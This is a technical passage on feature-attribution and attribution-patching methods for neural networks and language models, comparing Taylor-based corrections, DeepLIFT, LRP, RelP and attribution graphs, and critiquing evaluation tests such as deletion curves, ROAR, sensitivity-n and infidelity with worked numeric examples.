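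Several of the ties may only show that both methods reached the floor, whatever its cause. The floor may also account for most of the 69% first-order error for Pythia's most important heads. A better approximation could not remove error caused by the floor, so the 69% may not show a severe failure of linear approximation.

### What was infeasible at 8 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients or Integrated Hessians, a second-order method, on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They estimated that ten steps of integrated gradients for each head separately would take about 25 GPU-days per task. One second-order step took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours.

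Zhang and Wang attribute the difference to batching, but a product that covers all the heads at once mixes each head's own curvature with its interactions. Batching is even harder to reconcile with the five-step result on Llama, because the heads have to move after the first step. If they all move together, the method follows the same joint path as EAP-IG, so its scores no longer estimate separate effects. If each head moves alone, five steps take ten backward passes per head, the same amount of computation that ruled out integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang say that each step reuses local curvature information, but their algorithm computes a new gradient and a new product at every step.

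Exact patching takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt on Llama, and the experiments needed those passes anyway to obtain the true effects. Correcting only the heads that the reliability score flags takes less compute. On GPT-2's names task, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. However, one could also patch the flagged heads instead of correcting their estimates.

### Where the higher-order terms go

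When there are several inputs, an exact total attribution does not determine how to divide it among them. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* analyses this division by expanding the output in a Taylor series around the baseline. Terms with one variable are called independent effects, and terms with several are called interaction effects. Each attribution score is a weighted sum of these effects, and methods differ in the weights they use.

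The function x²y has a single term around a baseline of zero, and that term is an interaction. With x = 2 and y = 3, its value is 12. Four methods divide it in four ways:

| Method | Score for x | Score for y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Zeroing one input at a time | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, moving both | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 6 | 12 |

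Gradient times input scores each variable as the term's value times that variable's exponent, 2 for x and 1 for y. Integrated gradients averages the same slopes along the path. Both slopes grow in proportion to t², which averages ⅓, so each score is a third of its gradient-times-input value and the scores add up to 12. The Shapley value averages a variable's effect over every order in which the variables can be switched from baseline to input. Whichever variable is switched second produces the whole 12, so each gets 6.

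A second-order correction applied to each input separately gives the same scores as zeroing one input at a time. The first-order score for x is 24, and subtracting the curvature term, ½ × 6 × 2² = 12, reduces it to 12. The score for y needs no correction because the function is linear in y. The full second-order estimate for zeroing both inputs together is a fall of 36 − 36 = 0. The true fall is 12, which comes from the third-order term that the estimate omits.

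The Taylor-interactions paper proposes three principles for a faithful attribution. A variable should receive all of its independent effect, only the variables involved in an interaction should share its effect, and their shares should add up to the whole effect. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all three. Zeroing one input at a time violates the third, because the shares it assigns for an interaction effect of 12 add up to 24.

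But the output falls by exactly 12 when either input is set to zero. These principles therefore test whether a method divides credit without double counting, not whether it matches the effect of intervening on one input.

### Why Integrated Hessians under-corrects

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues published in 2021, is designed to measure interactions between variables. It applies integrated gradients to the scores that integrated gradients produces, which splits each variable's score into one part for the variable itself and one part for each other variable. For x²y, it divides x's score of 8 into 5.33 for x alone and 2.67 for x with y.

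Zhang and Wang used this method as a baseline for correcting attribution patching, and it did worse than five second-order steps on all nine tasks. On GPT-2's names task, its error was 10.2%, compared with 3.0% for the five steps. They explain that it multiplies δᵀHδ by ¼ instead of the ½ that Taylor's theorem requires. The method integrates along two nested paths and weights the Hessian by αβ, where α and β are the fractions of each path covered. If H is constant, it is multiplied by the average of αβ, which is ½ × ½ = ¼.

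This accounts for only part of the method. For one variable, Integrated Hessians has two terms:

δ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ M′(a + αβδ) dα dβ + δ² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · M″(a + αβδ) dα dβ

For M = a² and a move from 0 to 3, the first term is 3 × 6 × ¼ = 4.5 and the second is 9 × 2 × ¼ = 4.5, which add up to the true change of 9. The sum is exact for any smooth function because applying integrated gradients twice preserves completeness. The under-correction appears only if the starting gradient, here zero, replaces the averaged gradient in the first term. The coefficient Zhang and Wang quote implies that their version made this substitution. Their result is therefore evidence against adding only the Hessian part to D, not against Integrated Hessians as a whole.

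### Curvature as a score in its own right

HETA uses second derivatives without trying to correct a first-order estimate. It scores how much each earlier token in a text contributes to a language model's prediction of a target token, as

Mᵢ · (βSᵢ + γIᵢ).

Mᵢ measures how much attention-weighted information flows from token i to the target position. Iᵢ is the change in the predicted distribution when token i is masked, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Sᵢ measures curvature. In the main experiments, β and γ are both 0.5.

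To estimate Sᵢ, HETA fills the positions of token i's embedding with random values of +1 or −1, multiplies this vector by the Hessian of the target's log-probability, and sums the absolute values of token i's entries in the product. It then averages this sum over several random vectors. The calculation doesn't involve δ or keep the sign of the curvature, so Sᵢ can't be used to predict whether a particular change would raise or lower the output, or by how much. Sᵢ is also 0 for a token whose effect is large but linear.

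Sᵢ is meant to use curvature to reveal influence where the gradient is close to zero. HETA's example, softplus far below zero, doesn't support this because the slope and second derivative both nearly vanish there. At z = −5, they are 0.0067 and 0.0066. The masking term Iᵢ can detect a token's influence in such a flat region because it is computed by rerunning the model with the token masked.

HETA's theory also claims that the scores approximately add up to the change in log-probability from masking all the context tokens. This assumes that the off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian are negligible. If they aren't, the stated error can be as large as

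½ Σ ‖Δxᵢ‖ · ‖Hᵢⱼ‖ · ‖Δxⱼ‖, summed over all pairs i ≠ j,

plus third-order terms, where Δxᵢ is the change in token i's embedding. For M = a₁a₂ with values of 2 and 3, this is 6, as large as the whole effect. Attention multiplies queries and keys computed from different tokens, so there is little reason to expect these blocks to be small in a language model. The additivity claim has a more basic problem as well, since the scores can't be negative but the total change can.

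The paper's two definitions of Sᵢ treat interactions differently. The theoretical section adds up the whole Hessian row for token i, including its interactions with every other token, while the estimator keeps only the token's own block. For M = a₁a₂, the first definition gives each factor a sensitivity of 1 and the second gives 0, so the version HETA computes misses the interaction.

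## Replacing the local slope with another rule

Integrated gradients and second-order corrections compute extra derivatives to make up for a misleading slope. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each unit by f′(z), the slope at the current value. DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and RelP still use one backward pass, but they replace f′(z) with a different number.

### DeepLIFT: the slope between the endpoints

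DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose as a remedy for saturation and for sudden jumps at kinks. Its rescale rule works as follows:

1. Run the network on a reference input (the baseline) and record every unit's value.
2. Run it on the actual input and record the values again.
3. In the backward pass, replace each f′(z) with [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰), where z⁰ is the pre-activation on the reference input. Linear layers keep their ordinary weights.
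4. Multiply the result for each input by that input's change from the reference.

If z and z⁰ are almost equal, the method uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

For the GELU unit whose input moves from −3 to 2, the gradient at the start is −0.012, while the slope between the endpoints is 1.96/5 = 0.392. Multiplying this slope by the input change of 5 gives the true effect, 1.96. Swapping the endpoints changes only the sign of the attributed effect.

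The rule also removes the jump in the ReLU example with a bias of −10. With a reference of zero, an input of 10.01 gets a score of 0.01, whereas gradient times input gives 10.01. In the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), with both inputs at 1 and a reference of zero, each input gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to the total change of 1 in the output.

### Why exact units don't make an exact network

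If a single chain of units connects the input to the output, the rescale rule is exact for the whole chain. For M = G(f(z)), the rule multiplies Δf/Δz by ΔG/Δf. The Δf terms cancel, which leaves ΔM/Δz.

This no longer works when several inputs feed the same unit, because the slope is then calculated from their combined effect. Suppose two components each add 2.5 to the pre-activation of the GELU unit, so that patching both moves it from −3 to 2. The rescale rule gives each component 2.5 × 0.392 = 0.98. But patching only one moves the pre-activation to −0.5, which changes the unit's output by −0.15. The DeepLIFT score has the wrong sign and is more than six times too large in magnitude. The ordinary first-order estimate, −0.03, is too small in magnitude but much closer.

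Computing the right slopes for a single patch requires the value that every later unit takes when only the patched component changes. Finding those values means running the patched model, and that run already gives the true effect.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out another case where the rescale rule is misleading. A network can compute the smaller of two inputs as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With i₁ = 5, i₂ = 3 and a reference of zero, the output is 3, and the rule attributes all of it to i₂, even though setting either input to zero would lower the output by 3. Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, separates the positive and negative changes in a unit's input and averages their effects over both orders of adding them. It gives each input 1.5, which is also its Shapley value but only half the effect of removing that input.

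*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that the rescale rule agrees with integrated gradients within a single layer, so DeepLIFT amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. Across layers the two methods can differ, because an average of products is not generally the product of the averages. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially for simple models, but not for recurrent networks that multiply activations.

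In those networks, DeepLIFT also loses completeness. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and a baseline of zero, the output is 4, but each input gets a score of 4, so the total is 8.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the network's output among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among that unit's inputs, and repeats this step down to the input of the network. In the basic rule, LRP-0, an input's share is proportional to its value times its weight, which is its contribution to the unit's pre-activation. A variant called ε-LRP adds a small constant to the denominator of each share to avoid dividing by zero.

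The rules are designed for conservation, meaning that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. For example, a ReLU unit with no bias, weights 2 and −1, and inputs 3 and 2 receives contributions of 6 and −2, so its output is 4. If the unit's relevance is also 4, the inputs receive 6 and −2. A bias would absorb part of the relevance, so the inputs' scores would no longer add up to the output.

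Conservation fixes the total of the scores but doesn't make each score accurate. Setting the first input to zero turns the unit off, which lowers the output by 4, not 6.

Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP gives the same scores as multiplying the input by a gradient backpropagated with f(z)/z in place of f′(z). For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the gradient. On a ReLU network, ε-LRP is therefore gradient times input and has the same errors.

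For other functions, f(z)/z is the slope of the line from the origin to (z, f(z)). This equals the average slope of f between 0 and z only if f(0) = 0, as for tanh and GELU. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid or softplus units.

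The table compares the three slopes on the GELU unit. The true change is 1.96 in one direction and −1.96 in the other.

| Number used in the backward pass | Slope at −3 | Estimate, −3 to 2 | Slope at 2 | Estimate, 2 to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, f′(z) | −0.012 | −0.06 | 1.085 | −5.43 |
| Ratio, f(z)/z | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.977 | −4.89 |
| Slope between endpoints | 0.392 | 1.96 | 0.392 | −1.96 |

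The ratio hardly improves on the gradient here because it is exact only for a change that ends at zero.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Montavon and colleagues later gave LRP a theoretical basis in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). They expand a function f around a root point x̃, a nearby input where f(x̃) = 0. Since the constant term is zero, the first-order expansion is

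f(x) ≈ ∇f(x̃) · (x − x̃),

and each term of the dot product becomes the relevance of one input. A good root point for a whole network is hard to find, so the method expands one layer at a time. It treats each unit's relevance as a function of the layer below and chooses a root point for that function.

A single unit already has infinitely many root points, and each common LRP rule corresponds to a way of choosing one. For the ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 2:

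| Rule | How it finds the root point | Root point | Score of first input | Score of second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Uses zero | (0, 0) | 6 | −2 |
| w² | Moves to the nearest root | (1.4, 2.8) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| z⁺ | Changes only inputs with positive weights | (1, 2) | 4 | 0 |

Each of the three pairs of scores adds up to 4. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting the second to zero raises it by 2, so none of the three rules matches both effects. The w² rule gives the second input a positive score, although that input lowers the output.

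### The objection that root points are underdetermined

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) argues that the theory doesn't justify these rules. In a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is reliable only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. The paper proves that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge this region.

If the root points stay constant under small changes to a layer's input, the decomposition reduces to the network's gradient times the distance from the root point. With a root of zero, this is gradient times input again. If the root points vary with the layer's input, the formula gains a term containing the derivative of the root point. The theory leaves this derivative almost unrestricted, so a suitable choice can produce any explanation.

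Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the usual rules keep root points in the same region as the input by calculating root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained three-layer ReLU network. Under every rule they tested, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay in another region. They consider an untrained network sufficient for a counterexample, but the test does not show how often this happens in trained networks.

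They also connect the theory to a practical finding by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, who showed in 2020 that the z⁺ rule can produce almost the same image explanation after the network's last layer is randomised. The rule multiplies matrices with only positive entries, and as the number of layers grows, their product converges to a rank-one matrix. The explanation then has the same pattern whichever class it is meant to explain.

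Arras and colleagues replied to the 2020 finding in 2022. They found that the z⁺ rule highlighted the relevant objects particularly well when a network answered questions about pictures of simple objects. They suggested that the problem might dominate only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 explanations. Changing the question moved the highlights, but the highlights looked the same when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer. They attributed the good results to the network's design, which feeds the question into the middle of the network, where it affects the activations directly.

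Proponents of LRP have also changed their recommendations. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) use z⁺ for convolutional layers and LRP-0 for the fully connected ones, which makes the explanation depend on the class again. Sixt and Landgraf agree that this is an improvement but note that the explanation is still insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

The objection undermines the claim that Taylor's theorem guarantees LRP scores. A particular set of rules may still predict the effects of interventions well, and researchers can test this directly.

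### RelP's rules

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies LRP to activation patching. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between two saved activations by the gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP and still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

Most of the rules freeze part of a calculation, which means they treat it as a constant in the backward pass. The forward pass doesn't change.

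| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| GELU or SiLU | Write the output as z times a factor between 0 and 1, and freeze the factor |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Freeze the denominator |
| Attention | Freeze the attention weights |
| Gated product | Halve the gradient |
| Linear layer | Use one of the standard LRP rules, such as LRP-0 |

The rule for activation functions is the ratio f(z)/z again. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) states it for any smooth activation function with f(0) = 0. For GELU, the ratio is Φ(z), which always lies between 0 and 1, while the gradient can be negative. This avoids the gradient's wrong sign for the saturated unit, but the estimate of 0.007 is still far below 1.96, so RelP doesn't solve saturation. Because RelP freezes the denominators, it also misses any effect that works only by rescaling the residual stream.

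### How well RelP agrees with patching

Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of "John and Mary" prompts in which the names swap roles. They didn't use the attention rule in these tests, so the gradient still passed through the attention weights. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the true effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

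| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
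| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Average | 0.61 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.91 | 0.48 → 0.93 |

RelP improves on attribution patching most for MLP outputs, and substantially for the residual stream. For attention outputs, attribution patching already does well in most models. RelP changes the correlation there by no more than 0.04 in six of the eight models, and lowers it slightly in GPT-2 Small. RelP also improves the results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, but its correlations are still only between 0.55 and 0.62.

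A Pearson correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. It can also depend heavily on a few extreme values. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching is unreliable for the first MLP layer, which works as an extension of the word embedding, and RelP matches the true effects there much better. Correcting this one layer may account for much of the rise in correlation from 0.20 to 0.99.

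It is also unclear which rule produces the improvement. The correlations measure the rules' combined effect, and the single-unit example gives little reason to expect a large gain from the activation rule. Frozen denominators could also explain the improvement, although attribution patching was no more accurate in the GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues retrained without LayerNorm.

### The half rule

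The half rule corrects the double counting that arises when the same input supplies both factors of a product. Arora and colleagues justify it for Llama-style models, in their work on neuron circuits, with the following argument:

1. Freezing the attention weights and the normalisation denominators makes those operations linear. Gradient times input then gives scores that add up to the output.
2. Freezing the sigmoid factor in SiLU leaves the gated layer as a product of two weighted sums of the same input, so gradient times input adds up to twice the output.
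3. Halving the gradient at each product makes the total correct again.

Completeness comes at the expense of the effects of single factors, which the ordinary gradient gets exactly right. For a gate of 2 and a value of 3:

| Change | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to zero | −6 | −6 | −3 |
| Gate and value to zero | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| Gate and value up by 10% | 1.26 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

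The half rule is correct only in the middle row. The last row matters for patching between prompts, where the replacement value is usually not zero. The completeness proof assumes a zero baseline, and for a small change the rule halves a nearly correct estimate.

The half rule can also change rankings, because it halves only the part of an effect that passes through products, once for each product on the path. Suppose one component has a direct effect of 1 on the output, and another has an effect of 1.5 that passes through one gated layer. If both changes are small, the half rule gives the second component 0.75 and ranks it below the first.

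### Attribution graphs

RelP scores how much each component contributes to the output. An attribution graph also shows how the components influence one another. Its nodes are neurons or learned features at particular positions in the text, and each edge measures one node's direct contribution to a later node.

Ameisen and colleagues built such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a replacement model that is easier to decompose than the original. It uses cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of MLP layers with only a few active features. Arora and colleagues instead keep the model's own neurons and change only the backward pass, using the RelP rules.

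Both approaches treat the attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants for a given prompt. Only linear steps then remain between the features of two layers, so the contributions to a feature's pre-activation add up exactly, apart from a constant. For gated neurons, the half rule also makes the contributions add up exactly. There is no approximation error to estimate within the substitute model, so the attributions' accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the substitute matches it.

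Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 2.0, with 0.8 coming from one earlier feature and 1.2 from all the others. In the substitute, which holds the normalisation denominator fixed, removing the earlier feature lowers the pre-activation to 1.2. In the real model, removing it also reduces the norm of the residual stream. If the denominator falls from 5 to 4 as a result, the other contributions grow from 1.2 to 1.5, so the pre-activation falls by 0.5 instead of 0.8.

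Freezing the attention weights can cause larger errors. The graph shows what information a head moved between two positions, but not why the head attended to them, because no gradient reaches the queries and keys. Attribution patching already tends to underestimate the effects of queries and keys whose patches change the attention weights, and freezing those weights sets the estimates to zero.

Transcoders reproduce the MLP layers imperfectly, and the reconstruction error appears in the graph as extra terms that nobody can interpret. Using the original neurons avoids this error because the forward pass is the original model's, but the problems with frozen operations remain.

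To calculate the weight of an edge between two neurons, Arora and colleagues also block the gradient through the MLP layers in between, which leaves only the direct effect. They then find the share of the later neuron's activation that comes from the earlier one and multiply it by the later neuron's score. For example, if the later neuron has an activation of 8, of which 2 comes from the earlier neuron, and contributes 1.2 to the output, the edge has a weight of 0.3.

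They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a question that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant in the original model, where attention and normalisation could change in response. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general concept of a state, even though that group's neurons had high scores.

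## Testing attributions to inputs

Researchers mostly test input attributions by changing pixels or words, rerunning the model and comparing the outputs with the attribution scores. Several tests use only the order of the scores, or ignore their overall scale, so they can't detect estimates that are all too large by the same factor. Infidelity is the test most closely related to Taylor error.

### Deletion and insertion

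The deletion test needs only the trained model and an example to explain:

1. Rank the input features by attribution score.
2. Replace the top feature with its baseline value, rerun the model and record the output.
3. Continue down the ranking until every feature is at its baseline.
4. Plot the output against the number of features replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better. Passing either test shows that the top-ranked features together have a large effect on the output.

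For M = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives scores of 2, 8 and 18. Deleting the features from highest score to lowest takes the output from 14 to 5, 1 and 0, which is the best possible deletion curve. But zeroing each feature alone lowers the output by 1, 4 and 9 respectively, so every score is twice the true effect.

The test can also go wrong because a partly deleted image is unlike anything in the training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that this alone may change the output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from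 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

Almost any ranking can therefore score well on a deletion curve. A gradient that accurately predicts the effect of realistic changes to a photograph may score badly, because covering parts of the photograph with grey patches is a different kind of change.

### Retraining after removal

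Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to separate lost information from unfamiliar inputs:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image, using the original network.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. Lower accuracy is better.
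5. Repeat the training five times, and compare the result with removing pixels at random.

A pass shows that the method found pixels whose information the remaining pixels can't replace.

In the original 2018 experiments, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that blocks negative gradients at ReLUs) did worse than random removal on three image datasets and at every percentage removed. Two methods that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes their variance.

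Squaring the scores, without averaging, made the three basic methods slightly better than random. Squaring only moves large negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top and adds no information about the network, so part of the original failure came from ranking scores by signed value instead of absolute value.

ROAR also evaluates a different network from the one the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues demonstrate ROAR on artificial data with 16 features. Only four contain the signal that determines the label, but all 16 contain a shared noise term. Deleting the other 12 first quickly lowers the accuracy of the original model, while retrained models lose no accuracy until all 12 are gone. Hooker and colleagues take this as proof that deletion without retraining rewards a bad ranking.

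However, the model in this example is linear, and the least-squares solution generally gives weight to those 12 features because they help it subtract the shared noise. Deleting them harms the model, and a first-order attribution would predict the change in its output exactly. Predicting this change doesn't improve the attribution's ROAR score, because a retrained model can remove the noise in another way.

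### Blurred maps score better

ROAR also tends to give better scores to smoother attribution maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) blurred maps before running the test in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet Gaussian blurring lowered the retrained model's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Another smoothing filter did so in 74. On ROAD, a later variant of ROAR designed to reduce confounding, the figures were 78 and 76.

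The arrangement of removed pixels can affect retrained accuracy, even when the pixels are chosen without using the network. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71.0% after half the pixels were removed at random, but 28.2% after a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole.

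Song and colleagues also give a minimal example in which the input is two random bits and the label equals the first. If an attribution method ranks the first bit higher for half of all models and the second bit higher for the rest, ROAR removes the first bit, the label's only source, half the time. If a processing step discards the attribution map and always ranks the first bit higher, ROAR removes that bit every time. The score improves, although the ranking no longer depends on the model.

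The 81 comparisons record only whether average accuracy rose or fell, and some of the changes were small. But earlier work noticed the same effect. The 2021 paper on predictive information found that smoothing its own maps raised their ROAR results to match those of two methods with naturally smooth maps. The bias may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that both tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

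A method can satisfy completeness and still score poorly on ROAR. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that integrated gradients did badly on the small images of CIFAR-10. In the 2021 tests on the same dataset, removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients didn't lower accuracy until 70% were gone.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues introduced sensitivity-n, which tests the sums of scores. An attribution has this property if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the fall in output when all n are set to zero. With n = 1 this tests single features, and with n equal to the total number of features it is completeness. Few attributions satisfy it exactly on a nonlinear model, so the practical test uses a correlation:

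1. Choose n and draw many random sets of n features.
2. For each set, add up the scores and measure the fall in output when those features are set to zero.
3. Calculate the correlation between the sums and the measured falls.
4. Repeat for other values of n.

A high correlation shows that sets with larger total scores have proportionally larger effects. It doesn't show that the totals are right, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. The test also has the deletion test's problem with unfamiliar inputs.

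### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. Their test subtracts a random perturbation I from the input x, and compares the change that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

Infidelity = 𝔼[(I · φ − (M(x) − M(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the vector of scores per unit of input, and 𝔼 is the average over perturbations. A low value means the scores predict output changes well for the chosen kind of perturbation.

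For a plain gradient, φ = ∇M(x). Setting δ = −I turns the expression inside the square into Δ − D, which is the approximation error E. The infidelity of a gradient is therefore its mean squared Taylor error, and the remainder theorem gives a bound in three steps:

1. If the norm of the Hessian is at most L along every perturbation, then |E| ≤ ½ · L · ‖I‖².
2. Squaring gives E² ≤ L² · ‖I‖⁴/4.
3. Averaging over the perturbations gives **infidelity ≤ L² · 𝔼‖I‖⁴/4**.

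Yeh and colleagues print L²/2 where this bound has L²/4. Their version is valid but twice as large as their own intermediate steps allow.

The bound is exact for M = a² at a = 3 with a fixed perturbation of 3. The error is 9, so the infidelity is 81, and with L = 2 the bound is also 4 × 81/4 = 81. Because the bound grows with the fourth power of the perturbation size, perturbations ten times as large can raise the infidelity by a factor of 10,000, so a few large perturbations can determine the average.

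The bound can be extremely loose when there are many features. Suppose the test adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit, and M has constant curvature L in one direction and none in the others. The infidelity is then 0.75L²σ⁴. But 𝔼‖I‖⁴ is 784 × 786 × σ⁴, because it includes noise in every direction, so the bound is about 205,000 times the infidelity.

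### The choice of perturbation

The scores that minimise infidelity are the least-squares linear fit to the output changes, so they depend on which changes the test includes. Yeh and colleagues show that different perturbations favour different methods:

| Perturbation | Scores with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | The gradient |
| Setting one feature to zero | The measured effect of doing so, per unit of input |
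| One fixed move to the baseline | Any scores that satisfy completeness |
| Random subsets with Shapley weights | Shapley values, per unit of input |

The test is very weak if it uses only one fixed move, because any division of the total among the features passes. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that an attribution is meaningful only relative to choices such as its baseline, path and perturbations, and they recommend that studies report these choices.

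In the published comparisons, Yeh and colleagues also multiplied each explanation by the constant that gave it the lowest infidelity. This makes methods with different units comparable, but it hides the error when a method's attributions are all too large by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, with random squares removed from the image, the gradient had an infidelity of 15.99, integrated gradients 16.03, and an approximation of Shapley values 5.78. Attributions optimised for removing squares reached 2.27, but they had an advantage because the test used the same perturbations.

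They also measured infidelity on an adversarially trained digit classifier, expecting its lower curvature to help. The gradient's infidelity fell by 85%, from 2.42 to 0.36, but that of integrated gradients, Shapley values and the optimised scores fell by 87% or 88%. Such a uniform improvement suggests a cause other than lower curvature. Infidelity is in squared units of output, so if the adversarially trained network's output changes about a third as much as the ordinary network's, every method's infidelity falls by almost 90% with no improvement in relative accuracy.

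### When the tests disagree with the Taylor error

The table applies gradient times input to two small functions. The first is the sum of squares, where every single-feature estimate is twice the true effect. The second adds a feature to the saturated network from earlier:

M = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.1x₃, with all three inputs at 1.

Gradient times input gives 0, 0 and 0.1, which are the exact effects of zeroing each feature alone.

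| Test | Sum of squares | Saturated network |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (best possible) | 4.33 (4.33) | 0.85 (0.58) |
| Sensitivity-1 correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity-2 correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Infidelity, zeroing one feature | 32.7 | 0 |
| The same after rescaling | 0 | 0 |

The inaccurate scores pass every test except infidelity without rescaling. The exact scores fail the deletion test because it removes x₃ first, while removing x₁ and x₂ together would lower the output by 1. They fail Sensitivity-2 for the same reason, since the pair x₁ and x₂ has the lowest total score but the largest joint effect. These failures show a limit of the scores for joint changes, but they are not evidence of error in the single-feature estimates.

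All these tests can miss the effect of a feature whose value equals the baseline. Suppose a pixel has value x, where black is 0 and white is 1, and the output is M = 1 − x². If the pixel is black, replacing it with a black baseline changes nothing, so a score of zero passes every test that uses this baseline. Replacing it with a white baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the first-order estimate of this change is zero because the gradient at x = 0 is zero.

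### Randomising the weights

The parameter-randomisation sanity check, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests whether an attribution depends on what the network has learned. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, either in one layer or progressively from the last layer to the first, and recomputes the attribution map. If the new map looks much like the old one, the attribution method fails the check. Adebayo and colleagues found that several saliency methods produced the same maps after randomisation.

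Yeh and colleagues ran an early version of this check in 2019. They randomised the final layer of a ResNet-50 and calculated the rank correlation between the maps before and after:

| Method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Scores optimised for removing squares | 0.13 | 0.28 |

How well a gradient map does on a randomisation test depends on whether the map shows the gradient's sign. Randomising the last layer changes many signs, but the earlier layers still respond to the same parts of the image, so the magnitudes of the scores tend to stay large in the same places.

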